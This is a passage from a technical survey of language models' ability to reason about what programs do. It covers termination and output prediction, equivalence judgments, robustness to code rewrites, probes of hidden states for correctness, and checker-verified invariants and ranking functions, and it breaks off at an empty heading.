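When GPT-5 and Claude correctly answered that a program does not terminate, the checker accepted their witness only about 41% of the time. Formatting errors caused few of the rejections. GPT-5 made none, so its rejected witnesses were well-formed graphs that did not prove that an infinite run exists.

The models didn't have to give a witness when they correctly answered "terminates", because the standard witness formats don't support termination. They could therefore earn full marks on two thirds of the tasks by giving the verdict alone. *Transition Invariants Revisited* (Beyer, Jankola and Lingsch-Rosenfeld, 2026) notes this gap in the formats and proposes an extension based on transition invariants, which are statements about how a program's state at one moment relates to its state at a later one.

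Sultan and colleagues also tried a simpler kind of evidence, a logical condition that describes exactly which inputs make the program run forever. Take this program:

```
x = int(input())
while x % 2 == 0:
    x = x + 2
```

The right condition is "x is even". The program does run forever when x = 0, but the answer "x = 0" counts as wrong because it leaves out the other even numbers. The solver Z3 checked whether each answer was logically equivalent to a human-written one.

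Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the exact condition 87% of the time on 40 short programs with linear conditions, and 76.7% of the time on 40 others whose conditions involve products or squares. Most of its wrong answers covered only some of the bad inputs or did not account for a check before the loop.

The 87% is not directly comparable with the 41% for witnesses, because it was measured on much easier programs. On the same 40 linear programs, Claude's witness graphs were right 80% of the time. The format therefore explains 7 points of the difference, and most of the rest probably comes from the choice of programs.

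### Long and concurrent programs

Scores fell steadily with the length of the code. The programs that GPT-5 correctly called terminating averaged 4,422 tokens, while those it wrongly called terminating, its most dangerous mistakes, averaged 13,492. Length may not be the cause, since longer programs also tend to have more variables and more complicated control flow.

GPT-5 failed on about 15% of the multi-threaded programs, in which several sequences of instructions run at once and can interleave in many ways. Most of these failures were false alarms. The model made almost no mistakes in the categories for simple loops, arrays and recursion. It failed on 1.3% of the "product lines" tasks, the largest group, which makes up about 26% of all tasks. A product line is a set of variants of the same software, so these tasks are probably less varied than you would expect from their number.

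### Had the models seen the answers?

The SV-COMP programs and their expected verdicts are public, so they may have been in the models' training data. Sultan and colleagues think memorisation is unlikely to explain the results, and give several reasons:

- The models could state non-termination conditions in a format that doesn't exist online.
- They did worse on longer and more complex programs.
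- GPT-4o did much worse than the reasoning models.
- Replacing the names of functions and variables with neutral ones did not reduce the reasoning models' accuracy.

The first piece of evidence is the strongest, because a memorised verdict would not supply the condition, though it comes from short programs. The second and third are weaker, because long programs may also be harder to memorise and GPT-4o differs from the other models in more than its lack of reasoning. The renaming test used HaltEval-prelim, the benchmark of 230 small Python programs from *CWM*, rather than the SV-COMP tasks. Testing models on newly written programs would be more conclusive, and Sultan and colleagues leave systematic tests with rewritten programs to future work.

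### Other predictors of termination

Written-out reasoning made a large difference in the 2025 results on HaltEval-prelim. The Code World Model, which Meta trained partly on records of running programs, scored 94% with reasoning and 37% when it had to answer immediately. Always answering "terminates" would have scored 50%. A model can score lower than that because an answer of "does not terminate" counts only if the model also gives an input that makes the program run forever.

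Smaller networks trained only to predict termination remain competitive. Alon and David used graph networks for this in 2022. Their *Transformers for Program Termination* (March 2026) replaces these with an ensemble of small transformers that read the program. Because non-terminating examples are extremely scarce, they chose training methods that give the rare class more weight, and combined models trained with different measures of error. They report that the ensemble beat each of its members, the graph-based methods and powerful off-the-shelf language models. Differently trained models may share fewer errors than ten answers from one model, but their agreement doesn't prove that the prediction is correct either.

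The same scarcity of infinite loops limits how useful any of these predictors would be in practice. Suppose real software has 1,000 terminating loops for every infinite one, which is within the range that *CWM* gives, and a predictor classifies 97% of each kind correctly. It would raise about 30 false alarms for every infinite loop it found, so only about 3% of its warnings would be right.

### Predicting outputs and intermediate values

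A model only has to follow a single run to predict what a program returns on one input. The standard test is CRUXEval, which has 800 generated Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. The Code World Model scored 66.6% on it when it answered at once, 87.7% when it wrote out the variables' values line by line, and 94.3% when it reasoned in ordinary language. By April 2026 the best models scored above 99%, so the test no longer distinguishes between them.

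A harder test appeared in October 2026. Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, built 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them solutions to programming contests. One of the programs has this loop at its core:

```
zeros = ones = total = 0
for ch in s:
    if ch == "0": zeros, ones = 1, zeros + ones
    else: zeros, ones = ones, zeros + 1
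    total = total + ones
print(total)
```

Each case has four questions. The first two ask for the program's output on an input with a short run, here `00110`, and on one with a longer run, here `01` repeated 501 times, which takes 1,002 rounds. The other two ask for the values of several variables during the long run, at a point inside the loop and just after it. The models had no tools, so they could not run code.

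| Model, October 2026 | Output, short run | Output, long run | State inside loop | State after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high reasoning | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3, high reasoning | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high reasoning | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2% | 32.5% | 7.5% | 11.8% |
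| DeepSeek V4 Pro, no reasoning | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Turning reasoning on raised overall accuracy by 33 to 55 percentage points. One would expect this gain if following a program's run takes many consecutive steps, but it doesn't prove that a single forward pass could never follow a run.

The drop in accuracy from short to long runs is harder to interpret, because a longer input also changes which branches run, how large the numbers get and how long the answer is. Among 2,397 pairs of questions about the same Python program, 528 answers went from right on the shorter run to wrong on the longer one, and 147 went from wrong to right. After controlling for question type, a statistical analysis found no clear evidence that run length or the amount of data in memory predicted errors.

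Nearly every model failed all the questions about one library routine, which finds the cheapest way to send goods through a network. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning answered 6 of 120 correctly, and no other model or setting answered any correctly. The questions covered only 30 different inputs to this one routine, so the result is weak evidence about library code in general.

Models can also fail to predict that a program crashes or never stops. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, randomly changed the inputs of CRUXEval functions and kept those that caused errors. With the benchmark's usual prompt, which asks for an output without mentioning errors, GPT-5.2 correctly named the error in only 15% of cases. When the prompt included an instruction and an example about errors, GPT-5.2 reached 81%, and Gemini 3 Pro rose from 49% to 98%. Much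 of the failure was therefore due to the prompt. Of 36 inputs that led to infinite loops, Gemini 3 Pro recognised 64% with the usual prompt, and GPT-5.2 recognised none.

### Judging whether two programs are equivalent

Two programs are equivalent only if they behave the same on all inputs, so simulating one run is not enough to establish equivalence. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (Sun, Uchôa and colleagues, August 2026) tested nine models on whether they could judge the equivalence of contest solutions that people had written independently in C++, Java and Python. OpenAI's o4-mini did best.

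o4-mini's accuracy depended heavily on where the pairs came from. It was 97% on very short programs that a tool had modified, and 91% when one program was a copy of the other with renamed variables. For independently written Python programs from an existing benchmark, it was 82%. On the new dataset's Python pairs, o4-mini recognised 80% of the equivalent ones and 93% of the others.

Some small models barely distinguished equivalent programs from inequivalent ones. Mistral 7B called almost every pair equivalent, so it scored 100% on equivalent pairs and about 2% on the rest. Its overall score was about 50% because the benchmark has equal numbers of each.

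o4-mini made more errors on harder contest problems. From the easiest level to the hardest, the share of equivalent program pairs it recognised fell from 83.0% to 54.2%, and the share of non-equivalent pairs it called equivalent rose from 5.5% to 33.3%. It was also more likely to call two programs equivalent when their code looked similar, even after Sun and colleagues controlled for difficulty and length.

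The answers also varied between runs. When o4-mini judged 900 pairs three times each, its verdict changed on 162 of them, or 18%. It was wrong at least twice on 81 pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash were both right on 19 of those 81 and both wrong on 24. Because these pairs were selected for o4-mini's failures, the results don't measure how often the newer models err overall.

Some of the shared errors may be correct answers that were marked wrong. Step-by-step prompting corrected nine of the failures. Sun and colleagues inspected the other 72 and found problems with the expected answer in 17. They had labelled two programs equivalent if both passed a contest's tests, but the programs could still differ on an untested input. They had also labelled a pair different if one program failed, but a program can fail for being too slow even if it computes the same function.

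### Rewriting a program without changing its meaning

A model that represented a semantic property exactly would give the same answer for every rewritten version of a program. Experiments on this idea are older than today's reasoning models, and early ones tested small models on tasks such as writing captions for code. A typical rewrite changes names and structure:

```
def f(xs):
    n = 0
    for x in xs: n = n + x
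    return n

def f(path):
    data = 0; i = 0
    while i < len(path):
        data = path[i] + data
        i = i + 1
    return data
```

Both functions add up a list of integers. In April 2026, Spiess and colleagues published tests of such changes on CRUXEval, treating restructuring and renaming separately. The restructured versions had swapped operands, reordered blocks, converted loops or extra code that never runs. For renaming, they took common names from 50 popular Python projects, so the new names looked ordinary but had nothing to do with the function. They ran each new version to confirm its output was unchanged.

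| Model | Original | Restructured | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 95.8% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 76.4% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2% | 87.9% | 93.9% |
| Nemotron 14B | 68.6% | 57.9% | 66.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 66.1% | 61.7% | 61.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro lost little accuracy, and its drop after renaming was small enough that it could be due to chance. GPT-5.2 lost about 23 points, but the rewriting may not have caused the drop. GPT-5.2's accuracy also fell to 76% when Spiess and colleagues left the programs and inputs unchanged and only added instructions about types and errors to the prompt. With the original prompt and new inputs, its accuracy was 80%.

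GPT-5.2 may have scored 99% partly because it was familiar with the exact text of a public benchmark, so 76–80% is plausibly closer to its real ability under these conditions. Spiess and colleagues also used each model's default settings, and the models may do different amounts of reasoning at those settings. That could help explain why the much smaller GPT-5 Nano did better than GPT-5.2 on rewritten programs.

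The errors on new inputs were concentrated in certain programs. If GPT-5.2 had an independent 80% chance of being right on each input, it would get all ten new inputs right for about 11% of programs, but it did so for 56%. It apparently followed some functions reliably and others hardly at all, which an average over single inputs doesn't show.

Older models lost more accuracy on other tasks. *Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F* (2025) asked models to infer the types of functions before and after renaming. The most robust model, OpenAI's o3, kept 64% of its original accuracy, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept 62%. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) found that models judging equivalence were also sensitive to simple rewrites. Gemini 3 Pro shows that newer reasoning models can be much more stable, but it was tested on short functions with known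 inputs and may be less stable when judging termination or equivalence.

Rewriting a program can also change a static analyser's result, as the example with `x - y` showed. *A Categorical Basis for Robust Program Analysis* (2026) notes that many program analysis tools don't guarantee robustness, and describes a way to design analyses that tolerate changes such as renaming a variable or unrolling a loop.

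### Different routes to the right answer

Researchers can also keep the code the same and change what it means. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, published in September 2026, gave open coding models a program and formal rules for its language. The models had to predict whether the program would stop with an error and, if so, which rule it would break. Their accuracy dropped sharply when the rules changed the usual roles of keywords. The models relied partly on what familiar code normally does, even though the prompt contained the rules they needed.

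Getting better at following code also doesn't necessarily make a model better at repairing it. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment from *CWM* in which training on records of program runs raised a smaller model's CRUXEval score from 44.6% to 73.9%. After further training, the model scored 18.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, compared with 18.6% for a version trained without the records.

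High scores on new or rewritten programs are good evidence that a model has learned something about what code does, because memorised text would not be enough, but they don't show what it has learned. In the contest program above, a model could work through all 1,002 rounds, use the fact that the total after `k` copies of `01` is always `k*(k+1)` to calculate 501 × 502, or recognise the contest problem and apply a method it has already learned. All three give 251502, so a test that checks only the output cannot distinguish them.

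## Do models carry an internal signal of whether code is correct?

Simple classifiers can often predict from a language model's internal state whether a program will pass its tests, sometimes better than the model's stated confidence does. But much of this success may come from picking up on how hard the task is or how the code looks. Experiments so far have not shown that models' internal states contain a general signal of what the code does.

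### How a probe works

A transformer's activations are the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from one of these lists, without changing the model.

Many probes are directions. Researchers run the model on correct and incorrect programs and record the activations at one layer, either for the last token or averaged over the code. They average the lists for the correct programs, do the same for the incorrect ones, and subtract the second average from the first. Call the result v. A new program with activations h gets a score by projection onto v:

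score = (h · v) / |v|.

Here h · v means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, and |v| is the Euclidean length of v. Suppose the lists had only two numbers, with averages of (5, 2) for correct programs and (1, 2) for incorrect ones. Then v is (4, 0), and a program with activations (3, 9) scores 3. The second number has no effect because its average is the same in both groups.

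Another method, principal component analysis, uses pairs of programs for the same task. It subtracts one program's activations from the other's, centres these differences on zero, and finds the direction in which they vary most. Labelled examples then show which end of that direction corresponds to correct programs. If the programs in a pair differ more in length than in correctness, this method may find a direction for length. The difference between the mean activations of correct and incorrect programs includes the signal for correctness, but also anything else that differs on average between the two groups.

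A common measure of a probe is its AUC, the chance that it scores a random correct program higher than a random incorrect one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Tracking a robot

The clearest evidence that a model can represent what code does comes from a very small language. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a transformer on 500,000 random programs for a robot on an 8-by-8 grid. The robot can move forward, turn left or right, and put down or pick up a marker. The programs have 6 to 10 instructions, with no loops or branches. Before each program, the training text gives five starting grids and the final grid the program produces from each, but not the grids in between. After training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of examples.

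Jin and Rinard then trained probes on the model's activations as it wrote programs. The probes had to predict the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle after each instruction. Some probes were linear, and others were small networks with one or two layers.

| Probe | State now | State two instructions later | State now, left and right swapped | State now, all instructions reassigned |
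|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 60.1% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 72.5% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 77.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The last two columns control for what the probe itself learns. Since a probe trains on the robot's true states, it could learn the rules of the language and run the program itself. The activations would then only need to record the starting grids and the instructions. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed what the instructions mean, so that "turn right" might move the robot forward. They ran the same programs with the new meanings and trained new probes to predict the new states from the old activations. If the activations recorded only the grids and instructions, the new probes should have done as well as the original ones. They did worse in every case, so the model had apparently computed something about the original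 states.

The two-layer probe still reached 76.1% accuracy with all the instructions reassigned, so much of its accuracy may come from computation in the probe itself. The evidence about future states is also weak. Someone who knew the current state exactly, and guessed that it would be unchanged two instructions later, would be right 75.6% of the time. Only the two-layer probe beat this baseline, by less than two points, though it had to infer the current state from the activations.

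### Picking the correct program out of four

For ordinary code, researchers have mostly looked for a single direction that separates correct programs from incorrect ones. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, did this in four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One of their tasks is to add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list. In simplified form, a correct solution and a faulty one are:

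```
sum(x for x in lst[0::2] if x % 2 == 1)
sum(x for x in lst[1::2] if x % 2 == 1)
```

Positions start at 0, so the second line adds up numbers from the wrong positions. CodeLlama 7B assigned a higher probability to a program with this fault than to a correct one.

In the main test, each task had four candidate programs, one of them correct, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. On BigCodeBench, a benchmark of tasks that use software libraries, the candidate with the highest projection was correct 50% to 56% of the time. Choosing by the models' stated confidence gave the correct one 24% to 41% of the time.

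A weakness of this result is that the correct candidate was always the benchmark's reference solution, while the three wrong ones were failed attempts by other language models. A direction could therefore separate reference solutions from model-written code without detecting any fault. The models clearly assign different probabilities to the two kinds of code. Choosing the candidate with the highest probability was right only 5% to 6% of the time on BigCodeBench, far below the 25% expected by chance.

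Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues also had each model write ten solutions per task and ranked those, so that all the candidates came from the same model. On BigCodeBench, the direction fitted to that benchmark put a correct program first less often than random choice for all four models. A direction fitted to synthetic tasks, where one model had written both the correct and the incorrect solutions, beat random choice for three of the four. Both results fit the suspicion that the first direction partly measures authorship, but they are weak evidence because the models rarely solved these tasks and the differences involve only a few programs. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short, self-contained functions, the direction fitted to that benchmark beat the models' stated confidence for three of the four.

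### A direction depends on its examples

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues tested 576 configurations on the same four models in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (August 2026). They varied the method, the tokens, the wording of the prompt, the benchmark and the source of the training pairs. The best configuration for BigCodeBench used the mean difference, averaged activations over the code, and did not mention correctness in the prompt. It picked the correct candidate 71% to 77% of the time. On HumanEval the same configuration reached only 50% to 64%, and using the last token instead of the average gave 65% to 75%. The mean difference did better than principal components on both benchmarks, but no other choice was best on both.

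The source of the pairs mattered more on BigCodeBench than everything else combined. These are average accuracies for mean-difference directions, where guessing gives 25%:

| Pairs used to find the direction | Tested on BigCodeBench | Tested on HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Other tasks from the same benchmark | 56.7% | 52.8% |
| MBPP+, a set of beginners' tasks | 35.2% | 44.4% |
| Synthetic tasks | 21.5% | 42.6% |
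| Same benchmark, pairs differing only in a fault | 19.6% | 47.6% |

For the last row, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues made one small edit to each correct program, such as changing `a + b` to `a - b`, and kept the edited version as the incorrect program if it failed a test. The two programs in a pair therefore have the same algorithm, style and variable names. If the direction mainly represented correctness, removing these other differences should have made it clearer.

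The new directions separated unseen pairs of the same kind with 83.3% accuracy on BigCodeBench and 71.6% on HumanEval. But they did worse than guessing on BigCodeBench's ordinary candidates, and adding versions of the faulty programs with different names and structure made almost no difference. On HumanEval, fitting to single faults lowered the score by only about 5 points.

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues conclude that telling a program from a damaged copy of itself is different from judging an independent solution. The direction may partly measure how odd the code looks, because a mechanical edit can leave an unused variable or a nonsensical condition, whereas a language model's failed attempt usually reads naturally.

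### A signal before the code exists

*Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Klassert, 2026) reports that probes reached an AUC of 0.90 on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. The probes read activations from the work of the model under study on its solution. That model wrote all the programs, so authorship can't explain the probes' success.

A probe can do almost as well before the model has written anything. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter model 444 LiveCodeBench tasks and recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt. The model's first attempt passed the tests on 40% of the tasks. A linear probe on the activations predicted which attempts would pass with an AUC of 0.881. Prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.657, but the probe still reached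 0.842 after the linear effect of length was removed from the activations.

No code exists at that point, so the signal can only concern how likely the model is to succeed at the task. The most obvious influence on that is the task's difficulty. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) shows that linear probes can read difficulty. On problems from the contest site Codeforces, the probe's ranking correlated at 0.81 with human difficulty ratings.

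The wording of a task also helps predict whether a model will solve it. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations from before generation to predict success on LiveCodeBench, with AUCs from 0.67 to 0.91 across models and settings. A classifier given only the prompt's word counts reached up to 0.86. In their experiments on mathematics, the probes predicted a model's failures better than human difficulty ratings did, so the signal is partly specific to the model. The signal weakened when the model reasoned for longer, perhaps because success then depends more on what happens during the reasoning.

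### Why one attempt per task is not enough

A high AUC can come entirely from task difficulty. Suppose a model solves half of the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A predictor that uses only which half a task belongs to has an AUC of 0.90, although it uses no information about the particular solution.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the AUC into two parts:

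AUC = λ · AUC(within tasks) + (1 − λ) · AUC(between tasks).

Here λ is the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect attempt that come from the same task. Di Cicco's experiment had one attempt per task, so λ is 0 and the AUC only measures how well the probe compares different tasks. More attempts would not have changed Di Cicco's conclusion, because the activations at the end of the prompt are the same for every attempt at a task, which makes the probe's AUC within a task exactly 0.5.

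The AUC within tasks is informative for probes that read activations after the model has started writing. Bulut measured it on public data with 256 attempts at each mathematics problem. After four tokens of the answer, a probe had an AUC of 0.849 across problems. On the 22 problems with enough correct and incorrect attempts, the same probe's average AUC within a problem was 0.496, no better than guessing. A later check found a clear early signal in three of the 22 problems, and in two of those the failed attempts were much shorter than the successful ones. These probes read the beginnings of mathematical answers, so a probe that reads a whole program could do better.

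Even a signal that separates correct from incorrect answers to the same task may be superficial. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that compared pairs of answers to the same question and scored the correct one higher in 74% of pairs. A classifier that only counted words in the same stretch of text did about as well. The probe's success was concentrated in pairs where the incorrect attempt stated its final answer first.

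Klassert also tried to locate faults within programs already known to be wrong. In the best setting, the three highest-scoring lines included a faulty one 81% of the time. Task difficulty can't explain this, because all the lines in a program belong to the same task. But some kinds of line, such as loop bounds, may contain faults more often than others, and three guesses cover a large part of a short program. Telling faulty lines from correct lines was much harder when correct programs were included.

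### Agents that edit code

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits them and runs tests over many steps. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) collected 22,714 runs in which agents based on two open models attempted 1,231 repair tasks from real software. They trained linear probes to predict four things about the current code: whether it parses, whether it passes all the tests, whether fewer tests fail than at the start, and whether a test that used to pass now fails. The AUC reached 0.83 for predicting whether the code passes all the tests. Probes trained on one benchmark also worked on another, with an AUC typically 0.04 to 0.09 lower.

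When Silva and colleagues shuffled the labels, the AUC fell to 0.5. This shows that the probes were not just memorising labels, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. The code fails its tests at the start of every task and keeps failing until the agent edits it, so a probe that only detected whether the agent had made an edit would already beat guessing. The agent also reads the results of the tests it runs, and its activations may reflect those results without any analysis of the code.

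Silva and colleagues also found that probes could predict the outcome of future edits about 25 steps ahead. At that distance, the AUC for passing all the tests was about 0.55 on one benchmark and 0.65 on the other for one of the models, and at 50 steps it had fallen only to about 0.52 and 0.60. A signal that encoded a plan for a particular edit should keep fading with distance, whereas a signal of task difficulty need not, because the difficulty stays the same throughout. Silva and colleagues collected up to ten runs per task, so comparing runs of the same task at the same stage could test whether the probes detect more than difficulty.

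### What a probe could match

A probe adds only a little arithmetic to a forward pass, so the model and the probe together are still an algorithm that always stops. By Rice's theorem, no such algorithm can correctly decide a non-trivial semantic property for every program. The limits on what one forward pass can compute also apply.

A model's internal signal could match correctness exactly on a restricted set of programs. The robot programs have at most ten instructions and run on a small grid, so some network could represent every state without error, though the trained one did not. On everyday code, a probe can correlate strongly with correctness without matching it exactly.

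The labels in the studies of correctness come from test suites. HumanEval has an average of 7.8 tests per task and BigCodeBench 5.6. A probe could match all these labels and still classify a program as correct when it fails on an untested input.

### An experiment to separate meaning from correlation

A better experiment would vary the specification as well as the program. The two programs that add up odd numbers can be paired with two tasks:

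| Task | Program A, with `lst[0::2]` | Program B, with `lst[1::2]` |
|---|---|---|
| Add the odd numbers at even positions | Correct | Incorrect |
| Add the odd numbers at odd positions | Incorrect | Correct |

Program A is correct only for the first task and program B only for the second, so each task and each program appears in one correct pair and one incorrect pair. If a probe's score is the sum of a number for the task and a number for the program, the task's number doesn't affect how the two programs rank on that task. The probe therefore ranks them in the same order for both tasks, which is correct for at most one of them.

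Difficulty, length, authorship and how odd the code looks are properties of the task or the program alone, so adding up these clues cannot raise accuracy above 50% in this design. Counting words in the combined text doesn't help either. A probe that does better must use information about how the program relates to the task.

This could still be a shallow association, for instance between the word "even" and the text `0::2`. The test programs should differ from the training programs in both structure and subject, and include cases where the result only becomes clear after many steps. Researchers could also redefine some operations in the prompt, which would make some correct programs incorrect without changing their text. If the model represents what the code does, the probe's scores should change accordingly.

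Finding such a signal would not show that the model uses it. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, studied a similar question for short programs whose result is a single digit. They copied the activations from a model reading a program into a prompt without the code, and let the model's remaining layers finish the computation. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a linear probe could read the right digit an average of 10.7 layers before the remaining layers could produce it from the copied activations, so a probe can find information that the model cannot yet use.

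Researchers could shift a model's activations along the correctness probe's direction while the model reviews a program, and check whether its verdict changes. They would also need to shift the activations by the same amount in random directions, since any large disturbance might change the verdict.

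## What changes when a model must supply evidence that a program can check?

The model must support each verdict with a certificate, such as an invariant or a proof, that a separate program, the checker, accepts. If the checker is sound, the model's mistakes can waste time but can't make an incorrect program count as correct.

The model can therefore be wrong most of the time and still be useful. Suppose it finds a valid certificate in 1% of attempts, independently each time. After 300 attempts, it has a 95% chance of having found at least one, and the checker discards the rest. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses of language models because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. If no attempt succeeds, the answer is "don't know".

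### Four kinds of certificate

| Claim | Certificate | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|
| The program breaks its specification | A failing input | Runs the program on it |
| The program never reaches a bad state | An invariant | Checks three conditions |
| A loop always ends | A ranking function | Checks that it is bounded below and falls in every round |
| Any claim that the system's logic can express | A full proof, for instance in Lean or ACL2 | Checks that every step follows from the rules of logic |

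The first certificate can only show that a program is incorrect, so a claim of correctness needs one of the other three.

### One loop, four invariants

This loop adds 1 to `j` and `i` in turn:

```
i = 0; j = 0; b = 0; n = 0
while n < 200:
    if b == 1: i = i + 1
    else: j = j + 1
    b = 1 - b
    n = n + 1
assert i == j
```

It is a slightly simplified version of an example from Kamath, Mohammed and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging LLMs for Program Verification*. To prove the assertion, a model has to supply a statement I that meets three conditions:

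1. I is true when execution first reaches the loop.
2. If I is true and the loop runs another round, I is still true afterwards.
3. If I is true and the loop ends, the assertion is true.

An obvious first guess, the assertion `i == j` itself, meets conditions 1 and 3 but not 2, because after the first round `j` is 1 and `i` is still 0.

With a basic prompt, GPT-4 suggested that `n` is between 0 and 200, and that `b` is the remainder when `n` is divided by 2. Both statements are true in every round, so they meet conditions 1 and 2. But they don't mention `i` or `j`, so they can't prove the assertion, and condition 3 fails.

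With more detailed instructions, GPT-4 added the missing part: if `b` is 0 then `i == j`, and if `b` is 1 then `i == j - 1`. Combined with the earlier statements, this works:

1. At the start, `b` is 0 and `i` and `j` are equal.
2. If `b` is 0, the round adds 1 to `j` and sets `b` to 1, so `i` is now one less than `j`. If `b` is 1, the round adds 1 to `i` and sets `b` to 0, so they are equal again.
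3. When the loop ends, `n` is at least 200 and at most 200. Since 200 is even, `b` is 0, so `i == j`.

Each of these steps covers at most one round of the loop, so the check would take no longer if the loop ran a billion times.

A checker can also reject a statement that is always true. In this program `i` is never greater than `j`, but "`i` is at most `j`" does not meet condition 2 on its own. If `i` and `j` were both 5 and `b` were 1, the next round would make `i` greater than `j`. The program never reaches such a state, but the statement allows it. A model has to find a statement that meets the first two conditions, which is called an inductive invariant.

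### Combining a model's guesses

Kamath and colleagues built a tool called Loopy that prompts GPT-4 for invariants and passes them to Frama-C, a program that checks annotated C code. Frama-C turns the conditions into logical formulas and gives three automatic solvers up to 3 seconds to prove them. A solver can run out of time on a valid invariant, so Loopy can miss a success, but the timeout doesn't cause a wrong verdict.

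GPT-4 often produced all the necessary parts of an invariant but mixed them with false statements or spread them over several answers. In one program, a variable `x` had to stay below `n`. One answer said so for the case where the user's input was zero, and another for the case where it wasn't. Loopy therefore collects the statements from up to 15 answers and filters them with an older algorithm called Houdini:

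1. Assume that all the statements are true at the start of a round.
2. Remove every statement that is false when execution first reaches the loop, or that may be false after the round.
3. Repeat, because a statement that survived may have depended on one that is now gone.
4. When nothing more needs removing, check whether the remaining statements prove the assertion.

Each pass except the last removes at least one statement, so the number of passes is at most one more than the number of statements. Trying every combination of 50 statements would take about 10¹⁵ attempts.

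| Task | Programs | GPT-4, basic prompt | Loopy | UAutomizer | Loopy or UAutomizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertions, one loop with simple variables | 469 | 237 | 398 | 430 | 461 |
| Assertions, arrays or pointers | 169 | 60 | 127 | 12 | 128 |
| Assertions, recursion | 31 | 14 | 16 | 20 | 23 |
| Termination of one loop | 281 | 49 | 181 | 236 | 255 |

UAutomizer, a conventional verification tool, did better than Loopy on three of the four tasks but solved only 12 of the 169 programs with arrays or pointers. The two often succeeded on different programs, so using both was best on every task.

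Kamath and colleagues removed programs known to violate their assertions and kept only loops they believed to terminate, so a predictor that always output "correct" would have scored close to 100%. Loopy's 85% on the first task is much more informative because Loopy had to provide an invariant for each program counted as solved.

### Ranking functions

A ranking function proves that a loop ends because a quantity can't keep falling by at least a fixed amount without going below its lower bound. In this loop, the obvious candidate, `x`, doesn't work:

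```
while x >= 0:
    x, y = x + y, y - 1
```

If `x` starts at 0 and `y` at 3, then `x` takes the values 0, 3, 5, 6, 6, 5, 3, 0 and −4. *Feedback & Synthesis in LLM-Assisted Termination Proofs* (Medley and Manolios, 2026) gives a ranking function that does work, (y + 1)² + 2x. It is never negative while the loop runs, because `x` is at least 0. After one round it is y² + 2(x + y), which is 1 less. In the example, it falls from 16 to 8 by the time the loop ends.

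An early use of machine learning was to train a separate small network for each program, and use the network itself as the ranking function. Giacobbe, Kroening and Parsert describe the method in *Neural Termination Analysis*:

1. Run the program on sample inputs and record the variables at the start of every round.
2. Train a network whose output can't be negative, with a penalty for every recorded round in which the output falls by less than 1.
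3. Ask a solver whether the output falls by at least 1 in every possible round, including those that never occurred in the samples. If so, the loop always ends. If not, the answer is "unknown".

One of their example loops adds 1 to `x` while `x < y or x < z`. No linear expression is a ranking function for this loop, but max(y − x, 0) + max(z − x, 0) is, and a network with two hidden units can represent it. The method proved termination for more than 75% of a standard set of problems, mostly with fewer than ten units.

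Another of their examples shows why the check must cover all possible values:

```
while x*x*x < y: x = x + 1
```

The paper gives max(y − x, 0) as the ranking function. This is right if `x` starts at −1 or above, but not for all integers. If `x` is −2 and `y` is −7, the loop runs again, but the function is 0 before and after that iteration. Adding max(−x, 0) to the function corrects this. The problem could easily go undetected with a training set that has few negative numbers, but a solver that covers all integers would find it.

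Newer systems prompt a general language model for the certificate. *LLM-Guided Loop Bound Generation for Program Termination Verification* (ICML 2026) describes LIFT, which prompts the model for an upper bound on the number of rounds. The bound doesn't have to be exact. For the loop with `x` and `y` above, (y + 1)² + 2x + 1 is a valid bound, which gives 17 for a run of 8 rounds. Subtracting the number of rounds so far from the bound gives a ranking function, because the result falls by 1 each round.

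A sound checker tests the bound, and if the bound fails, LIFT prompts the model again with a description of what went wrong. LIFT proved that 152 of 171 public benchmark programs terminate, more than any of the tools it was compared with.

### What feedback helps

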